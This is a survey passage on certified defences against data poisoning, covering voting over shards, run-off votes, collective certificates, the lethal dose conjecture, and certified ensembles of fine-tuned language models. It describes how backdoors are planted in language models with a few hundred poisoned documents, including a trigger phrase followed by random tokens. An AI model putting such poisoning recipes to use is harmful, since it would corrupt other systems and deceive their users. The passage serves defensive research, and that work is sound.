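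Finite Aggregation requires d times as much training as DPA, and its gain in certified accuracy disappears for large attacks. At 500 changes on MNIST, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 had a certified accuracy of 31.1%, compared with 32.4% for DPA.

### A second vote between the top two labels

A majority vote uses only each network's first choice. A vote for "bird" doesn't change the margin between "cat" and "dog", even if the network scores "cat" much higher than "dog". *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores in a second round. The first round is an ordinary vote. In the second, every network votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher, and the label with more votes wins. The method needs no extra training and works with DPA or Finite Aggregation.

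In the earlier example, 180 of the 250 networks vote for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 30 for "bird". Suppose these are the only labels and "cat" wins ties. DPA gives a radius of 70. In a run-off, the 30 "bird" networks also choose between "cat" and "dog". If 24 of them score "cat" higher, "cat" wins the second round by 204 to 46. An attacker who wants "dog" to win then has to change 80 networks instead of 71.

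The certificate must also cover the first round, because the attacker can change which labels reach the second round.

One option for the attacker is to eliminate "cat" in the first round, which requires both "dog" and "bird" to overtake it. "Cat" leads "dog" by 140 votes and "bird" by 150, a combined gap of 290. Each changed "cat" vote narrows one gap by two and the other by one, reducing the combined gap by three. The attacker therefore needs at least 290/3 changes, which rounds up to 97.

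The other is to replace "dog" with an opponent that does better against "cat". Six changes are enough to put "bird" in second place. The run-off result then depends on how the 40 "dog" networks score "cat" and "bird". If 30 of them score "cat" higher, "cat" leads "bird" by 210 to 40 and the attacker needs 86 changes. The easiest attack is still the one with 80 changes, so the radius is 79.

But if 38 of the 40 score "bird" higher, the lead is only 182 to 68, and 58 changes make "bird" win. The radius is then 57, lower than DPA's 70. A run-off can therefore weaken the guarantee for a particular input, even though it helps on average.

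Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many changes each kind of attack needs and take the smallest number. For an attack that brings in a new opponent, the number is the larger of the changes needed to reach the second round and those needed to win it, because the same poisoned networks can serve both purposes. For an attack that eliminates the winner from a DPA vote, they build a table of the changes needed, working from small gaps to large ones. The entry for gaps of i and j votes is one more than the smaller of the entries for (i − 1, j − 2) and (i − 2, j − 1). With Finite Aggregation, where one example reaches several networks, they calculate only a lower bound.

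The proof holds even if the attacker can set a poisoned network's scores arbitrarily, because with DPA each insertion or deletion changes only one network, and so at most one vote in each round.

Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on the traffic signs. Most of the gain came at larger attack sizes. Against small attacks, certified accuracy sometimes fell slightly, because the second round also counts networks whose scores are unreliable for the input being classified. Repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.2 points, so training noise does not explain gains of this size. With two labels, the second round repeats the first, so the run-off has no effect.

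DPA with a run-off also takes less time to train than Finite Aggregation. For CIFAR-10 with B = 250, Rezaei and colleagues trained the DPA networks in about 3 hours on one graphics card, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took about 47 hours. At 20 changes, DPA with a run-off had a slightly higher certified accuracy than Finite Aggregation (37.9% against 37.6%).

### Several networks per shard

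A simpler way to use d times as much training is to train d networks with different seeds on each shard and average their scores. An anonymous reviewer of the run-off paper suggested this method, which Rezaei and colleagues call boosted DPA. The averaged networks cast a single vote, so a bad example still affects just one vote, and DPA's certificate applies as before. Averaging removes some of the randomness of training, so the shards' votes are right more often.

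The table compares the methods by certified accuracy. Changes are insertions or deletions, and d is 16 for both Finite Aggregation and boosted DPA.

| Dataset | B | Changes | DPA | Finite Aggregation | DPA with run-off | Finite Aggregation with run-off | Boosted DPA with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.4% | 32.0% | 37.2% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
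| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 22.1% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 40.7% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 49.1% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 20 | 22.8% | 26.0% | 26.9% | 28.9% | 30.6% |

Rezaei and colleagues summarise the advantage of boosted DPA with a run-off over Finite Aggregation as 12 to 27 points. These are the largest gains on each dataset, and all occur close to the ceiling of B/2. On MNIST, the gain was 12.8 points at 500 changes but only 2.8 at 300.

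The 27-point gain is from CIFAR-10 with B = 50 and d = 32, where certified accuracy at 20 changes was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. Almost all of the gain comes from boosting, since boosted DPA reached 46.9% without a run-off. But boosted DPA reached only 26.0% with d = 16. Averaging 32 networks instead of 16 should make little difference, and doubling d in the same way added less than one point on the traffic signs. The 27-point figure is therefore doubtful until someone reproduces it. The corresponding gain at d = 16 is 7.6 points.

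Boosting also takes more computation. With 50 shards and d = 32, the defender trains 1,600 networks instead of 50 and runs all of them on every input. A run-off alone can give higher certified accuracy than boosting alone. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, it certified 23.2% at 40 changes, compared with 21.9% for boosting with d = 16 and no run-off.

With each of these methods, the published certificates still cover at most B/2 changes, even if all the networks agree, because a single example can affect a fraction 1/B of the votes.

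### One poisoned dataset for all outputs

Certified accuracy lets the attacker use a different poisoned dataset for each output, which can greatly overstate the damage.

Suppose three networks vote on the labels of three images. Network 1 is wrong only about image 1, network 2 only about image 2 and network 3 only about image 3, so each image gets two correct votes and one wrong one. One poisoned example controls one network, which is enough to flip any single image, so all three radii are 0 and the certified accuracy is 0%. But an attacker who controls network 1 can flip only images 2 and 3, because the two correct votes for image 1 come from the other networks. The same holds for networks 2 and 3, so one of the three images is always still classified correctly. Ooi uses an example of this kind.

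A collective certificate bounds how many outputs in a set a single poisoned dataset can change. Chen and colleagues calculate it as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. For disjoint shards, there is one unknown per network, equal to 1 if the attacker controls that network and 0 if not, and at most r of them can be 1. For each test input, the program moves the controlled networks' votes from the current winner to a rival. It searches for the choice of networks that changes the most outputs. If the worst choice changes 3,000 of 10,000 outputs, at least 7,000 are guaranteed to stay the same, although the certificate does not identify which. Counting only the correctly classified inputs gives a bound on accuracy instead.

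The answer is exact if the attacker fully controls every network trained on a poisoned example, but finding it is NP-hard, so solving time can grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test inputs into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the damage. The sum is a valid bound because allowing the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each batch can only make the attack stronger. With one input per batch, this is the ordinary count of single-output certificates. Larger batches give tighter bounds but take longer to solve.

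For CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint shards, they obtained these bounds on accuracy:

| Insertions or deletions | Single-output certificates | Whole test set as one program | Test set in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.6% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 48.5% | 51.1% |

The batches did better than the single program because the solver, limited to about two seconds per input, could not finish the full problem and returned a loose bound. The gain of four points at 10 changes is about as large as Finite Aggregation's and requires no additional networks.

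The benefit usually shrinks as the attack grows. With 20 networks trained on a dataset of bank customers, the collective certificate showed that an attacker could change 30% fewer outputs with one insertion or deletion, but only 4.5% fewer with four. An attacker with more poison can choose from more combinations of networks, and corrupting one of those combinations is likely to flip nearly every vulnerable output.

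### Why ordinary bagging fails early

The same framework applies to bagging with random subsamples. The program then needs a variable for every training example, because each example is used to train a different set of networks.

As Chen and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment showed, the smallest number of examples that reaches more than half of the networks is an upper limit on the poison that any certificate of this type can tolerate. Finding it exactly is also NP-hard, but the defender can keep it from being too low. If no example appears in more than s of the B subsamples, the attacker needs more than B/(2s) examples. (The paper has the size of the training set in place of B, apparently by mistake.)

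With random draws, s can be large. On the bank dataset, each of the 20 subsamples contained 5% of the 35,211 training examples, so an example appears in one subsample on average, but about a dozen will appear in six or more by chance. Two of these can together affect more than half of the networks if their subsamples don't overlap much, and ordinary bagging had no certified outputs at an attack size of two.

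Hash bagging replaces the random draws with hash functions. To train networks on k examples each, the defender splits the n examples into about n/k disjoint subsets. If more subsets are needed, the defender splits the whole dataset again with a different hash function, repeating until there are enough. For example, to train three networks on three examples each from a dataset of six, one hash function splits the data in half, and a second splits it again to supply the third subset. An inserted or deleted example affects at most one network per split.

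On the bank dataset, hash bagging certified that at least 92% of outputs would not change under an attack of size two. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, where ordinary bagging failed, hash bagging certified 92% of outputs against ten insertions or deletions, with about the same accuracy on clean data.

Hash bagging is the same as DPA when a single split supplies all the subsets. Chen and colleagues tested different settings and found that certified robustness was highest in this case. So although hash bagging lets the defender freely choose the number and size of subsets, it did not improve on DPA's disjoint shards. Reusing examples brings no advantage here because the program lets the attacker choose the affected networks separately in each split. Finite Aggregation, by contrast, gains from tracking which networks share an example.

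Ooi combines the two approaches in a more general program that covers Finite Aggregation and run-off votes. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, Ooi's program certified up to 14% more test inputs than single-output certificates for DPA and up to 9% more than Chen and colleagues' program. Ghitu and Wicker use a collective certificate for DPA on text.

Ooi's program can also account for the fact that some networks withstand a few poisoned examples. Ooi measures this with Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks the range of weights a network could have after training on poisoned data. The range widens at every step, so the method needs large batches, few passes through the data and small networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the method's bounds can become meaningless after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

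### Splitting by feature or by date

The defender can also divide the data by feature instead of by example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, give each model a separate set of features, such as certain columns of a table or certain pixels of every image. An attacker who controls r features can affect at most r models, even by poisoning those features in every training example and in the test input. This suits data from many sensors, where an attacker might take over one. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 11 of 1,024 pixels with an ordinary vote and 13 with a run-off. But every model trains on every example, so the certificate does not cover the insertion of even one example. The main theorem also assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

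*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) divides the data by collection date. If each model trains on one calendar month, an attack lasting a month or less can affect at most two models, however many examples the attacker inserts. The guarantee depends on the attack's duration rather than its size, which makes sense when poisoned examples are easy to produce. It requires timestamps that the attacker cannot forge.

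### The strongest results

For single outputs and arbitrary insertions or deletions, the best published figures on these image datasets still come from run-off votes. The best ensemble to use depends on B. On CIFAR-10, boosted DPA with a run-off did best with 50 shards, and Finite Aggregation with a run-off at B = 250. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described voting over partitions as the state of the art against general poisoning, citing DPA, Finite Aggregation and the run-off. For a whole set of outputs, Ooi's program gives tighter bounds than single-output certificates or the earlier collective ones.

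Newer methods mostly improve on DPA by assuming a more limited attack or using a particular kind of data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificate against label flips also did better on MNIST with few shards. With one type of base model, it covered a median of 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. SS-DPA's median of 645 is still higher.

For data linked in a network, the label-extending method of Gosch and colleagues generally restored the vote's accuracy to between 70% and 80%. To defend against poisoned links, they predict missing links, which allows any number of shards and increases the certificates accordingly. But if the attacker can poison both labels and links, the data are usually too sparse for more than about ten shards.

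## What small shards cost a deep network

Overlapping subsets and run-off votes don't raise the maximum amount of poison DPA can tolerate, so tolerating more still requires training each network on less data. On a dataset larger and harder than MNIST or CIFAR-10, splitting the data into even a few shards can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Accuracy on a million photographs

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They compared one network trained on all the images with votes over 3 to 16 shards. The table includes top-100 accuracy, which is how often the true class is among the 100 best guesses.

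| Shards | Images per class in each shard | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Top-100 accuracy of the vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 427 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 320 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 |
| 7 | 183 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 142 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 |
| 16 | 80 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 |

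With 16 shards, the ensemble lost about two thirds of its accuracy and gained certificates that cover at most eight insertions or deletions. Top-100 accuracy fell much less, so splitting is more practical when a rough answer is enough.

Longer training on each shard might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Wang and Feizi trained each network for 20 passes over its data, so a network with a sixteenth of the images made only about a sixteenth as many updates. They also made the networks narrower as they added shards, but this seems to have mattered little. On the full dataset, a network of half the width was only 1.8 points less accurate, whereas a vote over four networks of that width, trained on shards, lost 20 points.

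One way to estimate how many shards a dataset can support, before training the whole ensemble, is to train single networks on smaller and smaller parts of the data. The estimate is the size of the dataset divided by the size of the smallest part that still gives the desired accuracy. Suppose the target is a top-100 accuracy of 90%. One network reached 90.9% with a third of the images and 85.7% with a quarter, so the estimate is three shards. The ensemble's vote stayed above 90% with four shards and fell below it with seven. The rule is far too cautious on MNIST, where networks that were right half the time produced a vote that was right 93% of the time.

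### Training and running the ensemble

Only one network trains on each example, so splitting the data doesn't by itself make training slower. But every network takes some fixed time to start up. Levine and Feizi report that training 50 networks on CIFAR-10 takes about 75 minutes on one graphics card, while training 1,000 takes about five hours.

Prediction is a bigger problem, since every input has to go through every network, so 16 full-size networks need 16 times the computation of one. Wang and Feizi reduce this by dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of networks. With 16 networks, each layer is a quarter as wide. The work in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each network does about a sixteenth of the work. In theory, the ensemble then needs no more computation than one full-size network.

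The measured savings were smaller. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds instead of 14. The work in the first and last layers shrinks only in proportion to the width, and the last layer is large when there are 1,000 classes.

### How much poison any defence can tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that the task, rather than the voting scheme, limits how much poisoning a defence can tolerate. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner may not get the n clean ones it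 needs.

In the formal version, n is the smallest number of clean examples that lets some learner give the input its most likely label with at least a chosen probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. Under the conjecture, the attacker can reduce any learner's probability of giving the right label to chance level with an average of at most a constant times N/n changes. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat", because poisoning cannot affect them.

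Wang and colleagues prove this for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can already tell c classes apart and only has to learn each class's label. It needs about c examples to see the relevant class at least once. The attacker swaps that class's label with another throughout the training set, altering about 2N/c of the N examples. A learner that knows the labels only from the data then treats the wrong label exactly as it would have treated the right one.

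The other task is pure memorisation of m inputs, where knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's. The learner needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input, and the attacker only has to relabel the roughly N/m copies of that input.

If the conjecture holds, voting over shards achieves a radius within a constant factor of the best possible. A defender whose learner needs n examples can train N/n networks, and if the winner leads by a share g of the votes, the radius is about gN/(2n). The constant factor could still matter a great deal in practice, but a larger improvement would have to come from a learner that needs less data. Halving n doubles the number of networks and roughly doubles the radius.

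Wang and colleagues tested this remedy by varying the base models' training images with AutoAugment, a set of predefined ways to distort and recolour images. Networks then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. This let DPA use more shards, and at similar certified accuracy it tolerated about twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on the traffic signs.

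They also trained for three to five times as many passes, with smaller batches, so the recipes may not account for all of the improvement. One of the two recipes for CIFAR-10 came from an earlier search on CIFAR-10 itself, and the certificate doesn't cover poison that might have influenced that search. The other came from ImageNet and worked about as well.

The same reasoning explains why a nearest-neighbour defence had seemed to outperform DPA on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. That defence compared images by a fixed description of their edges, which takes very little data to use. When Wang and colleagues used the same description in DPA's base models, DPA became about as robust.

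### Noisy labels and the role of chance

Both proofs concern tasks in which every input has one correct label. With noisy labels, the conjecture appears false as stated. Suppose the training data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and the learner has to name the more likely side. It needs about 4,100 tosses to be right 90% of the time, so N/n is about 240. But heads leads by about 20,000 among all the tosses, so an attacker has to insert about that many tails to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two figures grows as the coin gets closer to fair.

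A third proof by Wang and colleagues, for classes that form round Gaussian clouds, has a related gap. They show that poisoning a fraction of about Δ/c is enough, and that a learner needs at least about c/Δ examples. Here c is the number of classes, and Δ is small for inputs almost as close to the centre of another class as to their own. To confirm the conjecture, they would also have to show that about c/Δ examples are enough. Near a boundary they aren't, because distinguishing two Gaussians that overlap almost completely takes about 1/Δ² examples from a class. The proof therefore supports the conjecture only for inputs well away from a boundary.

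The coin example also shows that the best shards can be much smaller than n. Splitting a million tosses into shards of 4,100 gives about 240 voters and a radius of at most 120. With one toss per shard, each voter is right only 51% of the time, but the million voters give a radius of about 10,000. This works because the tosses are independent, whereas networks trained on small shards share many of their mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a vote over 1,000 networks with an average accuracy of 23% was right only 44.5% of the time. A vote over as many independent voters with the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

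Learning theory gives more precise limits for a targeted attacker. For data that no classifier fits perfectly, Chornomaz and colleagues proved a bound of about √(dh) on the additional error, where h is the poisoned fraction and d the VC dimension. They also cite a 2022 result by Hanneke and colleagues that when one of the available classifiers is always right, the best achievable error is about dh, and a deterministic learner can reach it. For d = 10 and h = 0.01%, the two bounds are roughly 3% and 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker still controls the same fraction of it.

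The square root comes from a problem in which the learner must predict a coin toss whose result the attacker already knows. As the coin's probability of heads rises from √h below one half to √h above it, a good learner must switch from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads. This range contains about 1/√h steps of width 2h, so the learner's chance of predicting heads rises by about √h in at least one of them. The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step. It can then change a fraction h of the training tosses to make the data look as if they came from a coin at either end of the step, and it always chooses the end that makes the wrong prediction more likely.

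A small subsample comes close to this limit for the coin. If h is 1%, the learner draws 100 tosses at random and predicts the majority result. The sample contains one altered toss on average, while the majority usually leads by about ten, so the altered toss seldom changes the prediction. Other learners can change their output completely after one or two alterations to a small sample, so Chornomaz and colleagues replaced subsampling with a random choice weighted towards accurate classifiers.

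Their learner works even if the attacker sees its random number. It calculates a probability for "heads", draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if the probability is above the threshold. Poison that lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.57 changes the prediction only if the threshold falls between those values, which has a 3% chance of happening. A deterministic learner in effect uses the same threshold every time, so an attacker can pick a coin whose data nearly always give a probability close to that threshold.

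### Certifying that an answer is correct

Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma introduced robustly reliable learners in 2022. Such a learner may abstain, but any answer it gives is correct as long as the true rule belongs to a known class of rules and the attacker has stayed within a stated budget. DPA's certificates don't guarantee correctness, but they rest on a weaker assumption.

Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood value exceeds some unknown cut-off, and an attacker may have altered up to 10 of 1,000 training records. The true cut-off misclassifies only altered records, so it must be among the cut-offs that misclassify at most 10. If all of these cut-offs give a new patient the same diagnosis, that diagnosis is correct; otherwise, the learner abstains.

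For deep networks this guarantee is empty. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every new input there are two networks that fit the training data perfectly but label that input differently. Blum and Saless (2026), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, address this by measuring each rule's complexity. Their learner outputs a label and a complexity level, and the label is correct if the true rule is simpler than that level and the poison is within the budget. The original method may need something close to retraining for every new input, so they also found faster algorithms for some classes of rules. The user still has to judge whether the true rule is simple enough, and nobody knows how to check that for photographs or text.

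### Certificates compared with known attacks

The published certificates guarantee much lower accuracy under poisoning than undefended networks seem to achieve. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example from MNIST in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* Finite Aggregation with B = 1,200 has a certified accuracy of 0% at 600 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. Yet the strongest indiscriminate attack they knew of needed 3% poison to lower a single undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

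The certified accuracy of zero at 600 changes is due almost entirely to the ceiling that B sets on the radius, and has less to do with the vulnerability of the digits. With B = 1,200, a radius of 600 requires a unanimous vote for the digit 0, which wins all ties because it has the lowest label. A unanimous vote for any other digit has a radius of 599. Only about a tenth of the test images could therefore qualify, and they fail because networks with an average accuracy of 77% never all agree. At 400 changes, Wang and colleagues still certified 64.3% of the test images. DPA with 3,000 shards has a ceiling of 1,500, and half of its test images have a radius of at least 509.

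Even so, a large gap remains. Suya and colleagues suggest that the certificates may be loose because they treat each test image separately and assume that a single poisoned example is enough to take over a network. The second reason probably matters more. When Wang and colleagues calculated how much one poisoned example could affect the whole test set at once, the guaranteed accuracy rose by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on MNIST. Such collective certificates have gained about four points for larger attacks on CIFAR-10.

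Wang and Feizi's backdoor experiments also suggest that networks are harder to take over than the proofs assume. They put a black square on some ImageNet training photographs, relabelled these as one target class, and measured how often the square then made the ensemble choose that class.

| Size of the square | Poisoned images | Attack success, one network | Attack success, 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
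| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

No certificate for 16 shards covers more than eight changes, but the vote almost completely stopped an attack with 1,281 poisoned images. Each shard contained about 80 of them, the same share as in the full dataset. Wang and Feizi attribute the result to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which a network trained on only a few poisoned images memorises them instead of learning the general rule that the black pixel means the target class. Splitting reduces the number of poisoned images per network but not their share, so it helps only against attacks whose success depends on the number.

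The gap may also exist because the attacks are weak. On MNIST, an earlier attack with 3% poison raised a network's error by only 1.1 percentage points, but a later one by some of the same researchers raised it by 9.6. There may be even better attacks that nobody has found. Wang and Feizi's attack was also simple, and they warn that attackers could design poison that avoids overfitting.

MNIST is also unusually hard to poison. Suya and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with 3% poison and found that the error rose by less than four percentage points on two pairs of digits, but by more than 30 on the Enron spam dataset. They attribute the difference to how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies, and how extreme a poisoned example can be. These attacks all aim to raise the overall error rate, but planting a backdoor can take far less poison. The 32 photographs that planted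 one with 70% success made up 0.0025% of the training set. The gap on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to other models' safety margins.

### How many pretrained models a vote would need

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents, which gives a concrete target for a certificate. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting, and for the smaller sizes they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They measured the attack by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

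A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share for this backdoor, and for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple kinds of backdoor, and more complex behaviour may need more poison.

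By DPA's formula, certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes 501 separately pretrained models if they all agree, whichever label wins ties. It takes more than 625 if 90% vote for the winner and 10% for one rival, and more than 833 if the split is 80% to 20%.

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, following a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If a defender split this text among 501 models, each would get about 520 million tokens, which by the same rule is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. Training the whole ensemble would take about 1/500 of the computation used for the original model, but each model would be far less capable. To keep all 501 models at full size, the defender would need about 130 trillion tokens of separate text and 501 times the computation.

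The attack doesn't need more documents when the training set grows, so this certificate becomes more practical with larger collections of text. With 10 trillion tokens, each of the 501 models would get 20 billion, enough to train a billion parameters. But an attacker could poison more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who edits Wikipedia at the right moments could poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. If that were also the share of poisoned documents, the ceiling of 1/(2k) would limit each shard to 185 documents, too few to train a language model.

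In practice, far fewer models than the 501 the certificate requires might stop the attack. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents. With five models, an attacker has to corrupt three, and even if the attacker can choose the shards, 250 documents spread over three come to about 83 each. If smaller models trained on less text also resist 83 documents, five models would be enough. Unlike the five-model vote, though, the certificate would still hold if someone found a way to plant the backdoor with a single document.

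## Language models fine-tuned on shards

Few defenders could pretrain hundreds of language models, but fine-tuning hundreds of copies of one pretrained model takes fairly little compute. Each copy already has general language ability, so a small shard can be enough to teach it a task. The resulting certificate covers only the fine-tuning data and assumes the pretrained model is clean.

### Splitting texts by word

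*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this approach for text classification. It fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to defend against backdoors in which an attacker adds trigger words to many training texts. DPA defends poorly against such attacks. If an attacker poisons 1% of a dataset of 5,823 texts, or about 58 texts, DPA would need well over 100 shards of about 50 texts each to certify a prediction.

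TextGuard hashes words instead of examples, assigning each word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. It splits every training text into m shorter texts, each of which contains the words from one group and keeps the original label. The defender trains one classifier on each group's texts, then splits test inputs in the same way and takes a vote among the classifiers. A one-word trigger therefore reaches only one classifier, however many training texts contain it. The method also sorts the words within each shorter text, so an attacker cannot use word order as a trigger.

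With a one-word trigger in 10% of the training texts, certified accuracy was 36% on film reviews, 60% on toxic comments and 75% on news topics. DPA and bagging both had a certified accuracy of 0%. However, each classifier receives only a fraction of the words. On the toxic comments, with 10% poisoning and seven groups, accuracy on inputs without the trigger was 76%, compared with 97% for a single classifier.

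The guarantee also does not cover changes to the labels, because when an attacker mislabels a text, the wrong label goes to all m classifiers. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the output with that of an ensemble trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger. They chose the wrong labels at random, so their certified accuracies do not cover an attacker who chooses which texts to mislabel.

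### From one token to a sentence

Ghitu and Wicker extended voting over shards to generated text. In their ensemble, every base model reads the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, then votes for the next token. DPA's formula gives a radius for each vote, which holds only if the preceding text stays the same. If poison changes the third token, the models read different text before the fourth vote, so that vote's certificate no longer applies.

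The certified radius of a whole answer is the smallest radius over all its token positions. Suppose the five tokens of an answer withstand 9, 7, 4, 8 and 6 changes to the training data. After four changes, the first token is the same, so the second vote starts from the same text and has the same result. The same reasoning applies to each later token, so the whole answer withstands four changes.

Ghitu and Wicker call this stability, meaning that no token changes. Stability is often stricter than necessary, because a harmless rewording also counts as a change. Their second property, validity, means that an attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

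### Targeted Partition Aggregation

To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, and the attacker wants "Sure" to win:

| Votes changed | "I" | "Sorry" | "You" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
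| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The attacker does best by always taking a vote from the leading token. The first two votes come from "I", which then ties with "Sorry", so the attacker must reduce both from there. If "Sure" loses ties, validity holds under any five changes. Stability holds under at most one, because moving two votes from "I" to "Sorry" makes "Sorry" win by 9 to 7.

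DPA's formula, applied only to "I" and "Sure", would guarantee just four changes because it ignores the need to overtake "Sorry" as well. (The last line of the published algorithm gives the target's final vote count, so the defender has to subtract the votes it had at the start.)

Validity is weak when the models disagree about what to write. If the 20 models split evenly among ten harmless tokens, three changed votes are enough for "Sure" to win, compared with 11 if they all choose the same harmless token.

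The defender feeds in a harmful phrase one token at a time and calculates a radius for each next token, as if the ensemble had already written the earlier ones. Blocking one token is enough to rule out the exact phrase, but the certificate covers only that sequence of tokens at the start of the answer. A paraphrase needs its own certificate, and so does the same phrase after an opening such as "Of course".

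### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because the models have to wait for each other each time. Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write several tokens alone, after which the models vote on the whole phrase. The same formulas apply, with phrases in place of tokens. Longer phrases reduce the waiting but split the vote, because "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" count as different choices.

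In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from voting on single tokens. Later phrases had larger radii because many models were by then producing the same standard refusal. Phrase voting also reduced the computation needed for validity by a factor of five.

In a conversation, an attacker may have to make the model repeat a harmful answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify the prompts of a conversation collectively. Their calculation treats the prompts as fixed, but in a real conversation the first answer becomes part of the next prompt, so an attacker who changes that answer also changes the later prompts. The experiments did not test this effect because they used batches of 100 prompts from a test set.

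### Choosing tools

The largest experiment tested an agent that must choose the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 examples each. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

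The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the smallest number of changes with which an attack could succeed, so a radius of 249 certifies robustness to up to 248 insertions or deletions, or 124 alterations.

For half of the requests, at least 497 of the 500 models chose the same tool. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 agreed far less, even when each was trained on 200 images. The shared pretrained model probably accounts for much of the difference.

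The test counted all other valid tool calls as harmful, so validity meant almost the same as stability, and DPA's formula would have given about the same radius. Choosing one of 150 tools is also closer to classification than to writing free text.

A third of the ensemble's choices were wrong, and a wrong choice also gets a certificate if enough models agree on it. The radii of the wrong choices cannot be determined from the median. At least half of all choices had a radius of 249 or more, so the share that was both correct and certified at that level could be from 17% to 67%.

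Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Spreading them over many cards would reduce the wait but not the total computation. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that all the models could share the earlier layers. This was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

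### Preference tuning

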